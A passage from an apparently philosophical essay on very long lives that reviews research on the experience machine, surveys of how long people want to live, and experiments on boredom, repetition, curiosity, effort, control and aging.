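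Refusals need the same scrutiny. Yudkowsky's determination never to take the discovery pill shows what he wants now, but not how he would feel afterwards or whether he would be worse off. A fairer test would vary the current without telling the patient, record how she felt each time, and ask her after several weeks with it switched off whether she still wanted it. If she did, and had kept up her friendships and her work while it was on, her request would deserve much more weight than one made during stimulation.

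## What people say they would choose

Very few people have had a switch wired to their brains, so researchers who want to know who would accept one mostly ask about imaginary offers. The most famous offer is of much more than bare pleasure, and comes from *The Experience Machine*, a passage in Nozick's book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a device that would make its user think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. He asked whether she should plug in for life.

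Nozick's 1989 version of the experience machine, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, removes several easy reasons for refusing to plug in. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, other people can use them too, and the user forgets that she ever plugged in. If pleasure is all that is good for a person, as hedonists think, she should accept. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside. The argument challenges any theory on which only a person's mental states can affect her wellbeing. Philosophers treated it as decisive for decades, and Dan Weijers listed 28 who had written that it was.

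Most people refuse, and the simplest explanation would be that a real life is better for the person living it. The strength of this inference to the best explanation depends on whether anything else explains the refusals equally well. The refusals alone don't prove that contact with reality is good for anyone, just as most people's desire to be rich doesn't prove that a contented monk is missing something.

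In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing, and 66 of them (84 per cent) refused the machine. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the set-up, such as a worry that the machine might not work properly. Others cited responsibilities to other people, which are a good reason to refuse but have no bearing on which life would be better for the students themselves. Philosophers did no better in Löhr's study, *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, which found such lapses in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

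### Already inside the machine

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man in sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. In the wording quoted by the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), the man admits that somebody else should have been in the machine and offers to erase your memory of the conversation if you stay.

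De Brigard varied what he told undergraduates about the life waiting for them outside. When he told them nothing, 54 per cent chose to return to reality. Only 13 per cent did when he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent did when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. When he stressed that the life outside was nothing like the one they knew, 41 per cent chose to return.

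De Brigard's explanation is that people are attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real. If they cared only about reality, they would have left in every version, and if they cared only about pleasure, they should at least have been tempted by Monaco. Psychologists call an irrational preference for leaving things as they are "status quo bias". In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends this explanation and adds that risk aversion may also play a part.

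There is less evidence for it than its fame suggests. Each version went to about 24 students, so the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is a single person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the 13 per cent from the prison version, which makes the attachment look much stronger than it was. Basil Smith ran a similar test in 2011 on a more varied sample from two countries. He stressed that people would have to start afresh in reality, and 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine.

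Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that De Brigard's reversal doesn't remove status quo bias, because it only makes the machine the status quo. But if attachment to the familiar were the only influence, nearly everyone should have stayed when De Brigard told them nothing about the outside, and about half chose to leave. Reality itself seems to have attracted people too, about as strongly as the familiar did.

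Smith doubts that the attachment is a bias. A woman who unplugs from the machine loses her husband, her friends and the town she grew up in, and it is reasonable for her to mind. Williams's account also suggests that she would mind, since her reasons for going on living depend on particular people and projects, and in this story they are all inside the machine.

### Removing the distractions one at a time

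Weijers wanted a scenario that favoured neither side, so he wrote about a stranger called Boris. Boris has just discovered that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, switching between them without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked which choice would be best for Boris, leaving aside everyone else.

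About 55 per cent of some 80 students said Boris should choose the machine, compared with 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) breaks the 40-point rise into three steps. The middle figures in this table are calculated from the size of each step.

| Scenario | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 16% |
| Rewritten to remove distractions, choosing for oneself | about 32% |
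| The same, choosing for a stranger | about 44% |
| The stranger has already spent half his life in the machine | 55% |

The last step, making neither life the status quo, directly accounts for only 12 of the 40 points. Choosing for a stranger should also weaken a person's attachment to her own life, and if that whole step counts too, the total is 24 points. Attachment to the status quo therefore explains between 30% and 60% of the change, and clearing up the story explains the rest. An earlier run of the last comparison, with 217 students, also produced a 12-point gap, so that part of the result looks fairly solid.

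Even with the rewritten scenario, 45 per cent recommended the much less enjoyable life to Boris because it was real, or for another reason that the changes had not removed. Weijers concludes only that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

### When both lives are equally pleasant

A person can think Boris should plug in to the machine without being a hedonist. If contact with reality is worth three points a year to him and the machine offers five extra points of pleasure, he should plug in, even though contact with reality is good for him. Rowland thinks many of Weijers's students reasoned like this. De Brigard's prisoner case fits the same pattern, since people give up reality more readily when it is miserable than when it is pleasant.

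To test this, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

This result seems to count strongly against hedonism, which implies that the two lives are equally good, but the encyclopedia's article raises two objections. The first is that Rowland did not let people answer that the lives were equal, though only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. The second, more serious objection is that people could choose reality without giving up any pleasure, so even someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that reality matters should choose it. Rowland's result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much, or whether they are doing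 more than hedging.

### A pill, and a universal high

People's answers also depend on the device. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29 per cent of participants accepted an experience machine, while 53 per cent accepted an experience pill. People are used to pills, which may explain part of the difference. But the choice is also different, because someone who takes the pill feels better while still seeing the real world and talking to her real friends. This is closer to Pearce's raised baseline than to Nozick's tank, and the result suggests that many people who object to the tank don't object to artificial good feeling itself.

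People object strongly to a machine that provides only a pleasant feeling. In 2021 K. Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a machine that gives every sentient being a constant high, like that of heroin, with no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent agreed that this would be a good future to aim for. The wording invites a moral judgement about the whole world, so we can't tell from the answers how many would think the high good for themselves.

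### Company

Nozick's original thought experiment leaves it unclear what happens to the user's relationships, and this makes a large difference to what people choose. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) describes later surveys in which an experience machine holds one person, who meets improved but simulated versions of everyone she likes. Accepting is permanent, and the offer will not be repeated. Of 140 American adults, 42 per cent thought that accepting would be best for them. Weijers gave another 101 people a version in which their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact again. Of this group, 68 per cent thought that accepting would be best for them.

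Refusals fell from 58 to 32 per cent when reality no longer included the user's friends and family. Weijers takes this to mean that people matter more than reality. That is a fair reading, but a defender of Nozick can reply that being with one's actual sister, rather than a convincing copy, is a large part of contact with reality, so someone who loses that has lost most of the real things she wanted to stay for.

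Weijers also found that people who had felt more depressed in the past week were more willing to plug in, as were those interested in virtual reality. He tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance. The link with depression is still plausible, because people whose real lives feel worse give up less by plugging in.

Nozick's argument no longer works as a quick refutation of hedonism. The 84 per cent who refused the machine included people who distrusted the technology or worried about their families, and a hedonist can dismiss those answers. She still has to explain why nearly half of Weijers's students preferred a duller real life for Boris, a stranger. Attachment to the status quo can't be the reason, because Boris has no status quo. The surveys make it very likely that most people care about more than pleasure. Whether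 they are right to is a separate question, as it was with the discovery pill that Yudkowsky refused.

Almost all these offers are also for life. Someone who can expect another 1,430 years might refuse a permanent place in the tank but still choose to spend a decade there every century or so.

### How long people want to live

Surveys about longer lives are simpler, but small differences in the question change the answers greatly. For Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), interviewers telephoned 2,012 American adults. Before mentioning any new treatments, they asked, "If you had your choice, how long would you like to live?" The median answer was 90, and only about 9 per cent gave an age above 100.

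Later they asked the same people whether they would want medical treatments that slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Thirty-eight per cent said yes and 56 per cent said no. About four times as many people said yes as had earlier said, unprompted, that they wanted to live past 100. Most had probably never considered the possibility, as 54 per cent had heard nothing about it.

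Pew asked about treatments that would slow ageing but didn't mention health, so some people may have pictured forty extra years in a nursing home. Two-thirds of respondents expected longer lives to strain natural resources, and the same proportion thought that only the wealthy would get the treatments. Among those who thought the treatments would be good for society, 71 per cent wanted them, compared with 13 per cent of those who thought they would be bad. Some people may therefore have refused because they were worried about fairness or crowding, but others may have disliked the idea for themselves and then looked for social objections. Belief in life after death made little difference: 39 per cent of those who believed in it wanted the treatments, as did 37 per cent of those who did not.

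Nick Dragojlovic found much more enthusiasm in Canada, also in 2013, where 59 per cent of 1,231 adults wanted to live to 120 if scientific advances made it possible. Yariv Donner and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people for *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016). More than seven in ten wanted to live to 120 or beyond if they could be sure of staying healthy, and fewer than six in ten if they could not.

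Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey (2021), in *Who Wants to Live Forever?*, asked 911 adults whether they would use a treatment that let them live for ever. A third said they would, 42 per cent said they would not, and the rest were unsure. Young adults, people in early old age and the very old gave broadly similar answers, but they preferred to stay at different ages. On average, young adults chose 23, people in early old age 42 and the very old 50.

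| Question | Survey | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Names an age above 100, unprompted | Pew Research Center | 9% |
| Wants treatment to slow ageing and reach at least 120 | Pew Research Center | 38% |
| Wants to reach 120 if science allows it | Dragojlovic | 59% |
| Wants to reach 120 or more, with health guaranteed | Donner and colleagues | over 70% |
| Would use a treatment to live for ever | Barnett and Helphrey | 33% |

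The surveys used different samples as well as different questions, so the table can't show exactly how each change of wording affects the answers. The two comparisons within a single survey are more reliable. They show that people want more years when someone presents them as a real option, and more still when those years are healthy.

It would help to know how much people's answers depend on having company and being able to stop. Pew's wording implies company, since the average person would live to 120 too, but someone offered eternal life alone might reasonably think of Elina Makropulos. Weijers's result about friends and family suggests that company could have a large effect. The right to stop, which made a large difference to the case for taking the elixir, may matter even more. An easy experiment could test this by offering half the respondents a treatment they could end at any time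 and the other half one they could not.

Pew's results by age group suggest how people might answer if they could decide in stages. Among adults under 30, 19 per cent wanted to live no longer than 78, compared with 6 per cent of those aged 65 and over. More people apparently find 78 too soon to die as they get closer to it, although people who wanted short lives may also be less likely to reach 65. But fewer of the older group favoured living to 120, at 31 per cent compared with 40 per cent of the under-30s. Older people seem to want somewhat more life than the young expect to want, but not vastly more.

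### Happy, meaningful or interesting

Someone who accepts more years still has to choose what kind of life to lead. In *A Psychologically Rich Life* (2022), the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate argue that research on wellbeing has concentrated on happy and meaningful lives and neglected a third kind, the psychologically rich life. This is a life full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. It needn't be happy or meaningful, since some of those experiences may be unpleasant and they may not benefit anyone else.

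Oishi and colleagues asked 3,728 people in nine countries, including Angola, India, Norway and the United States, about their ideal lives. Participants first rated descriptions of a happy life, such as "comfortable" and "stable", a meaningful life, such as "virtuous" and "fulfilling", and a rich life, such as "dramatic" and "full of surprise". They then had to choose one of the three. Depending on the country, between 50 and 70 per cent chose the happy life, between 14 and 39 per cent the meaningful life, and between 7 per cent (Singapore) and 17 per cent (Germany) the rich life.

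The researchers also asked people what they most regretted and how undoing it would have changed their lives. About 28 per cent of Americans and 35 per cent of Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. Both shares are larger than the share of people who chose such a life outright in any country, perhaps because people looking back notice chances they gave up for comfort.

These figures fit poorly with Yudkowsky's picture of a good long life, which centers on novelty and challenge, since most people would choose comfort if they had to pick. But "happy" is a familiar word in every language and "psychologically rich" is not, so fewer people may have chosen the third option, and this may explain part of the difference between countries. The forced choice also suits an ordinary lifespan better than a very long one, because someone who lived 1,430 years and spent only one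 year in eight on adventures would still have about 180 years of them.

The happy life in this research is stable and comfortable, so a person could choose it and still be horrified by the idea of entering the experience machine.

### Guessing how it would feel

A desire theorist can treat all these answers as direct evidence of what would be good for people, at least if people understand what they are choosing. A hedonist can use them only as predictions of how people would feel, and there is good evidence that people predict their feelings badly.

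In 1998 David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman asked students in California and the Midwest how satisfied they were with their lives, and how satisfied someone like them would be in the other region. The two groups were equally satisfied, but both expected Californians to be happier. When people compared the regions, they thought about the weather, which matters little for most of an ordinary day. Similarly, someone asked about living for a thousand years will think about the strange parts, such as outliving their country, and overlook ordinary ones such as eating breakfast.

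People also underestimate how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported in 2013 on more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people thought they had changed a good deal in the past ten years and would change much less in the next ten. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. If tastes are so hard to predict over a decade, a 30-year-old who is sure she would have had enough by 90, or sure she would never tire of life, is relying on tastes she may not have by then.

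Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that some of the best-known errors in predicting feelings came partly from how researchers asked. People had predicted how they would feel about a particular event, such as an election, and then reported how they felt in general. When both questions were about the event, the predictions were considerably more accurate. Someone may therefore predict quite well that she would grieve for a friend who refused the elixir, but have very little idea how she would feel on most days a century later.

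## Experiments on boredom, curiosity, effort and choice

Arguments about very long lives rely on some simpler claims about boredom, curiosity, effort and choice, and psychologists have tested many of them.

### With nothing to do

In *Just think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) left students alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, without phones or pens, and asked them to entertain themselves with their thoughts. The 146 students in the first six studies rated their enjoyment at 5.1 on average, near the midpoint of a nine-point scale. The team also asked 15 people to sit at home and think, and another 15 to read, listen to music or browse the web. The thinkers rated their enjoyment at 3.2 on average and the others at 6.9, a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

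The gap also appears outside the United States. *Cross-cultural consistency and relativity in the enjoyment of thinking versus doing* (2019) repeated the comparison with 2,557 people in 11 countries, and in every country people enjoyed doing something more than just thinking. Buttrick concludes in *Cultural Differences in Intentionally-Enjoyed Thought* that thinking for pleasure seems no better than proofreading.

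The 2014 paper is better known for its electric shocks. Students felt a sample shock, then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that would deliver another. Among the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid a second shock, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women gave themselves at least one. One man pressed the button 190 times. Wilson's team concluded that being alone with their thoughts was so unpleasant that it drove many people to shock themselves.

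In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Kieran Fox and colleagues objected that 57 per cent of participants never pressed the button and only 17 per cent pressed it more than twice, so nearly everyone spent nearly all the time thinking. In *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied that they had expected people to enjoy their thoughts and were surprised by the results. That makes bias less likely, but it doesn't explain why people pressed the button.

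*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people shock themselves to escape from thinking, in which case they should pick the mildest distraction available. It reports four experiments with about 250 people. In the first, 62 of 70 people shocked themselves, and most of the 70 tried every strength on offer, including one stronger than a shock they had found slightly painful. When the researchers added a button that did nothing, 30 of 34 people still used the ones that hurt. Giving people pleasant topics to think about made no significant difference. People also pressed most in the first few minutes, which is unexpected if mounting boredom was the cause.

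Eder and colleagues think people shocked themselves mainly out of curiosity. They note that fewer people did so after trying every button beforehand, 47 of 59 compared with 62 of 70. This evidence is weak because their test appears to treat the earlier figure, 62 of 70, as exact. An ordinary comparison suggests that chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. But the rest of their evidence is good, and people in the first three experiments rated the wait as slightly pleasant on average.

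People clearly prefer having something to do, but the shocks are poor evidence that idleness is unbearable. The experiments also produced only temporary boredom, because the participants, unlike Elina Makropulos, knew the session would end after fifteen minutes.

### Doing the same thing again

*Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies, with 3,356 participants, on whether people overestimate how dull repetition will be. In the first, described in *Bored?* (O'Brien, 2026), researchers stopped visitors as they left a genetics exhibition in Chicago. They asked some to predict how much they would enjoy going round again immediately, and sent others back in. The first group expected the repeat to be duller, but those who went round again enjoyed both visits equally, according to Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy*. People who rewatched a film or replayed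 a video game sometimes enjoyed it less the second time, but the drop was smaller than others had predicted.

After watching a virtual walking tour of a city, 92 per cent of participants chose a tour of a new city over seeing the same one again. Most were willing to give up some of their pay, 12 per cent on average, to avoid the repeat, although it would have been at least as enjoyable as the new one.

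O'Brien attributes this mistake to people noticing things they missed the first time, which they can't imagine in advance because they missed them. Consistent with this, the mistake depended on how complex the thing was and how much people found in it that was new. People who predict that a long life would be tedious may be making the same mistake. But these experiments mostly measured a second visit, and there would be much less left to notice on a two-hundredth visit to the same exhibition.

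How quickly people tire of something also depends on what they pay attention to. In 2008 Joseph Redden gave 135 people 22 jelly beans each, to eat one at a time. A screen showed some of them only the number of each bean, and showed others its flavour as well. The beans were the same, but people who saw the flavours tired of them more slowly. Jeff Galak, Redden and Justin Kruger found in 2009 that people who had tired of something enjoyed it more again after recalling the variety of other things they had had. But when Redden and Kelly Haws had people count their swallows while eating a snack, they tired of it sooner. Over a very long life, people would probably enjoy familiar things more if they didn't count how often they had had them.

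These effects are real but may be brief. O'Brien asked people to eat popcorn one piece at a time, some with their fingers and others with chopsticks. The chopstick users enjoyed the popcorn more in the first round but not in the second, because eating with chopsticks helped only while it was new.

More variety doesn't always help, either. In seven experiments with about 1,200 people, published in 2024, Katy Tam and Michael Inzlicht studied people who could switch between online videos or skip ahead in them. People expected switching and skipping to relieve their boredom, but they were more bored than when they had to watch a single video through. Someone who can easily switch among endless things to read or watch might therefore enjoy them less than someone who has to finish what she starts.

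A person could also leave long gaps between repeats, as Fischer recommends for fireworks and favourite music. But five experiments by Hagen and O'Brien (2025), reported in *Lost time undermines return behavior*, suggest that she might then not come back. A long gap can put people off returning to something they love, even though they should be keener the longer they have gone without it. This may be because an ordinary day no longer seems a good enough occasion. The same can happen with old friends who haven't spoken for years. In a life of many centuries, the gaps could be far longer.

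### Giving the same thing again

Most research on hedonic adaptation concerns things people get for themselves. Ed O'Brien and Samantha Kassirer, in *People Are Slow to Adapt to the Warm Glow of Giving*, compared how people adapt to getting and to giving. In their first experiment, students received $5 a day for five days and had to spend it the same way each time, either on themselves or on someone else. Some bought the same coffee every day, for example, while others put the money in the tip jar at the same café each day. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Joy of Giving Lasts Longer Than the Joy of Getting*, the 96 students in the analysis started out about equally happy. Those who spent the money on themselves became steadily less happy over the five days, while the givers showed no significant decline.

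The first experiment had so few students that a slow decline in the givers' happiness would have been easy to miss. In the second, 502 people won five cents in each of ten rounds of a word game, either for themselves or for a charity they had chosen. This time the givers' happiness did decline, about half as fast as that of people who won money for themselves. At that rate the pleasure of giving would last about twice as long, which is useful but far short of centuries.

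The result also depends on someone wanting the gift. In a post-instrumental condition, no charity would need five cents, but people could still give others their time or company. O'Brien has said that he and Kassirer were also testing repeated conversations.

### Whether people choose what they are learning from

Yudkowsky thinks people want novelty they can learn from, not just change. A similar idea in curiosity research is that people are drawn to activities where they are making learning progress, meaning that their errors are falling. A learner who followed this rule would leave an activity once she had mastered it and give up on one she could never learn.

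*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 382 people with an online game. Players chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a member, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether they were right. After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, they made 250 more and could switch families at any time. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families, because there would be a test, and told the other 186 to play however they wished.

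| What determined a monster's favourite food | Share of guesses, told to learn | Share of guesses, free to play |
|---|---|---|
| The one feature that varied | 21% | 33% |
| One of two features that varied | 19% | 21% |
| Two features in combination | 23% | 22% |
| Nothing, because the food was random | 37% | 23% |

People preparing for the test used more than a third of their guesses on the family that nobody could learn, while those who were free to play slightly favoured the easiest. In both groups, the people who learned most were generally those who chose activities of middling difficulty.

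To find out what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues compared four models. In the simplest, people chose at random. The second scored each family by the player's accuracy over her last 15 guesses, the third by how much she had improved within those 15, and the fourth by a weighted sum of accuracy and improvement. In these three models, a higher score made the player more likely to choose a family, or less likely if the weight was negative. The researchers then adjusted the weights for each player to maximize L, the probability the model gave to the choices she had made.

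A model with more adjustable parameters can nearly always fit the data better, so the researchers compared the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters. It equals 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the probability the fitted model gives to a person's choices. Lower is better. Random choice gives each of 250 choices a probability of one in four, for an AIC of 693. The fullest model averaged 492, including the penalty for its three parameters, which corresponds to giving a typical choice a probability of about 38 per cent instead of 25. It was the best model for 71 per cent of the people told to learn and 74 per cent of those free to play, and beat each player's next-best model by about 22 points on average.

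This is good evidence that people keep track of their own improvement, whether or not anyone asks them to, but weaker evidence that they seek it. The standardised weight on improvement averaged only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, and it varied so much between players (a standard deviation of about 0.64) that many must have been moving away from families on which they were improving. Of the players guided mainly by improvement, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those drawn mainly to whatever they were getting wrong. The cause could partly run the other way, though, because a player who stays with a hard family and is about to master it will appear in the model to be attracted to improvement.

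Other experiments point in the same direction. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that adults stayed longer with an activity when they were learning more from it, and that things that looked new also attracted them. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found both tendencies in 102 four-year-olds playing a hiding game. But researchers disagree about what people are tracking. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that any change in performance, for better or worse, can be a sign that there is something to learn, and that new experiments are needed to tell the possible interpretations apart.

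The monster game resembles a world where machines know everything, in that the computer already had all the answers and nobody would ever need them. Even so, 52 of the 186 people who were free to play as they wished mastered every family that could be learned. This is somewhat encouraging for a mathematician whose theorem a machine has already proved, because her learning progress depends only on her own errors. But the players had to finish 250 guesses to collect their dollar, so their choices between monsters don't show whether they would have chosen the game over another activity.

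### Effort that people avoid and value

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word "flow" for complete absorption in an activity, and thought people were most likely to experience it when a task's difficulty matched their skill. In 2015 Carlton Fong, Diana Zaleski and Jennifer Leach combined the results of 28 studies and found that flow was moderately associated with this match. It was also associated with clear goals and a sense of control. Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires, so people who are already absorbed in a task may judge its difficulty to be about right.

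Experiments in which researchers set the difficulty have had less encouraging results. Derek Lomas and colleagues (2013) varied the difficulty of an online maths game, with about 10,000 players in one experiment and 70,000 in another. In almost every comparison, people played longer when the game was easier. The versions they played longest also taught them most slowly. Yudkowsky's remark that making a game easier doesn't always make it better may still be true, because the time people spend on a game is only a proxy for how good it is for them. But this evidence suggests that a machine that gave people whatever kept them playing would gradually make their lives easier and teach them less.

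People and other animals usually choose the easier of two ways to get the same reward. But people also run marathons, and they often value things more because they worked for them. Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola called this "the effort paradox" in a 2018 review.

There is plenty of evidence both that people find effort unpleasant and that they value what they make through it. Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld (2024) analysed 170 studies with 4,670 participants from 29 countries, and found that the more mental effort a task took, the more unpleasant feelings people reported while doing it. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely (2012) asked 52 people to bid for a plain IKEA storage box. Those who had just assembled it bid 78 cents on average, while those who had received it ready-made bid 48 cents. In further experiments, the extra value disappeared if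 people didn't finish what they were making or had to take it apart again.

These findings are compatible, because people dislike effort while they are making it and value the result afterwards. The woman who wants to build her own house, when machines could do it overnight, may be right that she would treasure it. But she will be most tempted to call in the machines halfway through, when the effort is at its worst and she has nothing finished to be proud of. Having to book the machines a month ahead, as with the mountain lift, would help her.

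*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* found that the effort people expected to make had no effect on how curious they were. But wanting an answer is different from being willing to work for it, and a machine that supplies answers on request satisfies people's curiosity without requiring them to work.

People can also learn to like effort. In 2022 Georgia Clay and colleagues gave 121 people a memory task and paid some of them according to how hard they tried, judging effort by signs of strain in the heart and blood vessels. Everyone then chose how difficult a set of maths problems would be, knowing there was no money for solving them. Those who had earned money for effort chose harder problems. Five online experiments with 1,457 people gave similar results overall.

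### The pleasure of choosing

In 2011 Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado scanned people's brains while they played a game for money. Before each round, a symbol showed whether the player would choose between two keys or have to accept the computer's choice. Choosing didn't improve players' expected winnings, but they rated the symbols for choice as more likable than the symbols for no choice. The symbols for choice also produced more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. That activity alone could reflect wanting without liking, so the players' ratings are more useful evidence of pleasure.

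People will pay to keep control. In a 2014 experiment by David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler, each participant could bet either on herself or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their own estimates of who was likelier to be right, participants should have bet on themselves 56 per cent of the time, but they did so 65 per cent of the time. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of her expected earnings to stay in charge. If this carries over to larger decisions, many people would keep running parts of their lives even when machines could run them somewhat better. The experiment is much weaker evidence of what they would do if the machines were ten times better.

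Having a choice is different from having many options. In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that 30 per cent of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3 per cent of those who stopped at a display of 24. The result became famous as evidence that too many options stop people from choosing. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants in 2010, the average effect of having more options was close to zero, though results varied widely between experiments. Yudkowsky's worry that extra options can do harm may be right for particular temptations, such as a drug nobody can give up, but the jam experiment is no longer good evidence that extra options are harmful in general.

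### Control in nursing homes

The best-known experiments on control outside the laboratory took place in homes for old people. In 1976 Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents on two floors of a nursing home in Connecticut. On one floor, the manager told 47 residents that they were responsible for their own lives there, and let each of them choose a plant to look after and a night to see a film. On the other floor, he told 44 residents how much the staff would do for them, and they received plants that the nurses watered. Three weeks later, the researchers rated 93 per cent of the first group as improved overall and 71 per cent of the second group as worse.

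Eighteen months after the experiment, 7 of the 47 residents in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second. Langer and Rodin first reported this difference as statistically significant, but they had miscalculated, and after a correction in 1978 it fell short of the usual standard. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between groups of this size about one time in eleven. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers assigned whole floors to each condition, and a good nurse or a bout of flu on one floor could have produced some of the difference. People still repeat the claim that looking after a plant halves an old person's risk of death, which is based on this difference of six deaths.

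Richard Schulz ran a smaller but better-controlled experiment, also published in 1976. He divided residents of a retirement home into four groups of about ten, and students visited three of the groups for two months. The first group decided when each visit would happen and how long it would last, the second only knew when to expect the student, and the third had visits without warning. The fourth had no visits. Residents who controlled the visits ended up happier and healthier than those who had surprise visits or none, but those who only knew when a visit was coming did about as well.

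Control may therefore benefit people partly by letting them know what will happen next. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's call for stable rules, which let a gardener plan for her tomatoes even if she had no say in the rules.

The visits stopped when the experiment ended. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months later and reported in 1978 that the two groups who had benefited had declined sharply, while the others had stayed much the same. The result is fragile because the study had so few people, but it is plausible, since losing something good can be worse than never having had it. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that Langer and Rodin's residents had done better because they came to see themselves as more capable, whereas the residents in Schulz's experiment had relied on a student for their visits. If they are right, a machine that gives people control over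 their affairs should also leave them with the skills to keep it, particularly if the machine might later take that control back.

### From months to centuries

Schulz and Hanusa's 42-month follow-up is the longest in any of these experiments, and it covers about a quarter of one per cent of 1,430 years. We can't extend such results by drawing a straight line through them. Suppose someone's happiness with a daily coffee falls from 6 to 5 on a seven-point scale between the first day and the fifth. If it keeps falling at the same rate, it will reach the bottom of the scale on day 21. But if it is levelling off at 4.9, she could enjoy her coffee almost as much as on day five for a thousand years. On day three, the two predictions differ by only about a quarter of a point, which an experiment with 96 people could easily fail to detect.

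Asking why an effect occurs is more promising. If repeats stay enjoyable because people notice new details, repeats should become dull when the details run out. Suppose an opera contains 1,000 details worth noticing, and at each performance a listener notices 5 per cent of those she has missed so far. After 135 performances, fewer than one would be left. If she went once a month, that would take a little over eleven years, unless she forgot some of what she had noticed. Parfit's lasting love of *Figaro* would then need another explanation.

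Two explanations of why people enjoy effort and choice fit the experiments equally well but make opposite predictions about a very long life. People may be built to enjoy choosing and striving, and the enjoyment could then last as long as their brains stay the same. Or they may have learned to enjoy them because choosing well and trying hard have usually been rewarded, as Clay's participants learned to prefer harder problems. That enjoyment could fade over decades in a world where machines always choose better and effort is never rewarded. Every participant in these experiments grew up in a world where effort and choice made a practical difference, so we can't tell from their answers which explanation is right.

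## What actual lives show

Some people have already experienced part of what a very long life would involve. The very old have had the most time to get bored. Lottery winners have less need to earn a living, and professional Go players have seen machines overtake them at their life's work.

### Getting older

For most of adult life, people seem to get less bored as they age. We would expect the opposite if everyone were slowly becoming like Elina Makropulos. Alycia Chin and colleagues (2017) had nearly 4,000 American adults report what they were doing and feeling every waking half hour for about ten days, and younger adults reported boredom more often. Differences in how people spent their time explained up to a third of such gaps between groups, so older people may be less bored partly because they no longer sit through lectures or work in dull first jobs.

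The psychologist Laura Carstensen and her colleagues paged 184 adults five times a day for a week to ask how they felt, then repeated this with the same people five and ten years later. They reported in 2011 that the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings improved into people's sixties and then levelled off. That balance can improve without anyone feeling more joy. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) presents surveys in which pleasant and unpleasant feelings both declined over the same stretch of life, while satisfaction with work and home rose.

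Eileen Graham and colleagues combined 16 long-running studies in 2020 and found that openness to experience, the personality trait that includes curiosity and a liking for new ideas, tends to decline through adulthood. This makes the good news about boredom less reassuring, because a person who wants less will be bored less often. On Williams's view, she could run out of reasons to live without ever feeling desperate.

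Daniela Jopp and Christoph Rott reported in 2006 that 91 centenarians in the Heidelberg area were about as happy as middle-aged people. But few people reach 100, cheerful people may be more likely to get there, and those with severe dementia can't answer a questionnaire. In 2008, Denis Gerstorf and colleagues studied Germans who had died between the ages of 70 and 100, and found that their life satisfaction began to fall about three times as fast some four years before death. If this decline comes mostly from nearness to death, a healthy 300-year-old might not experience it.

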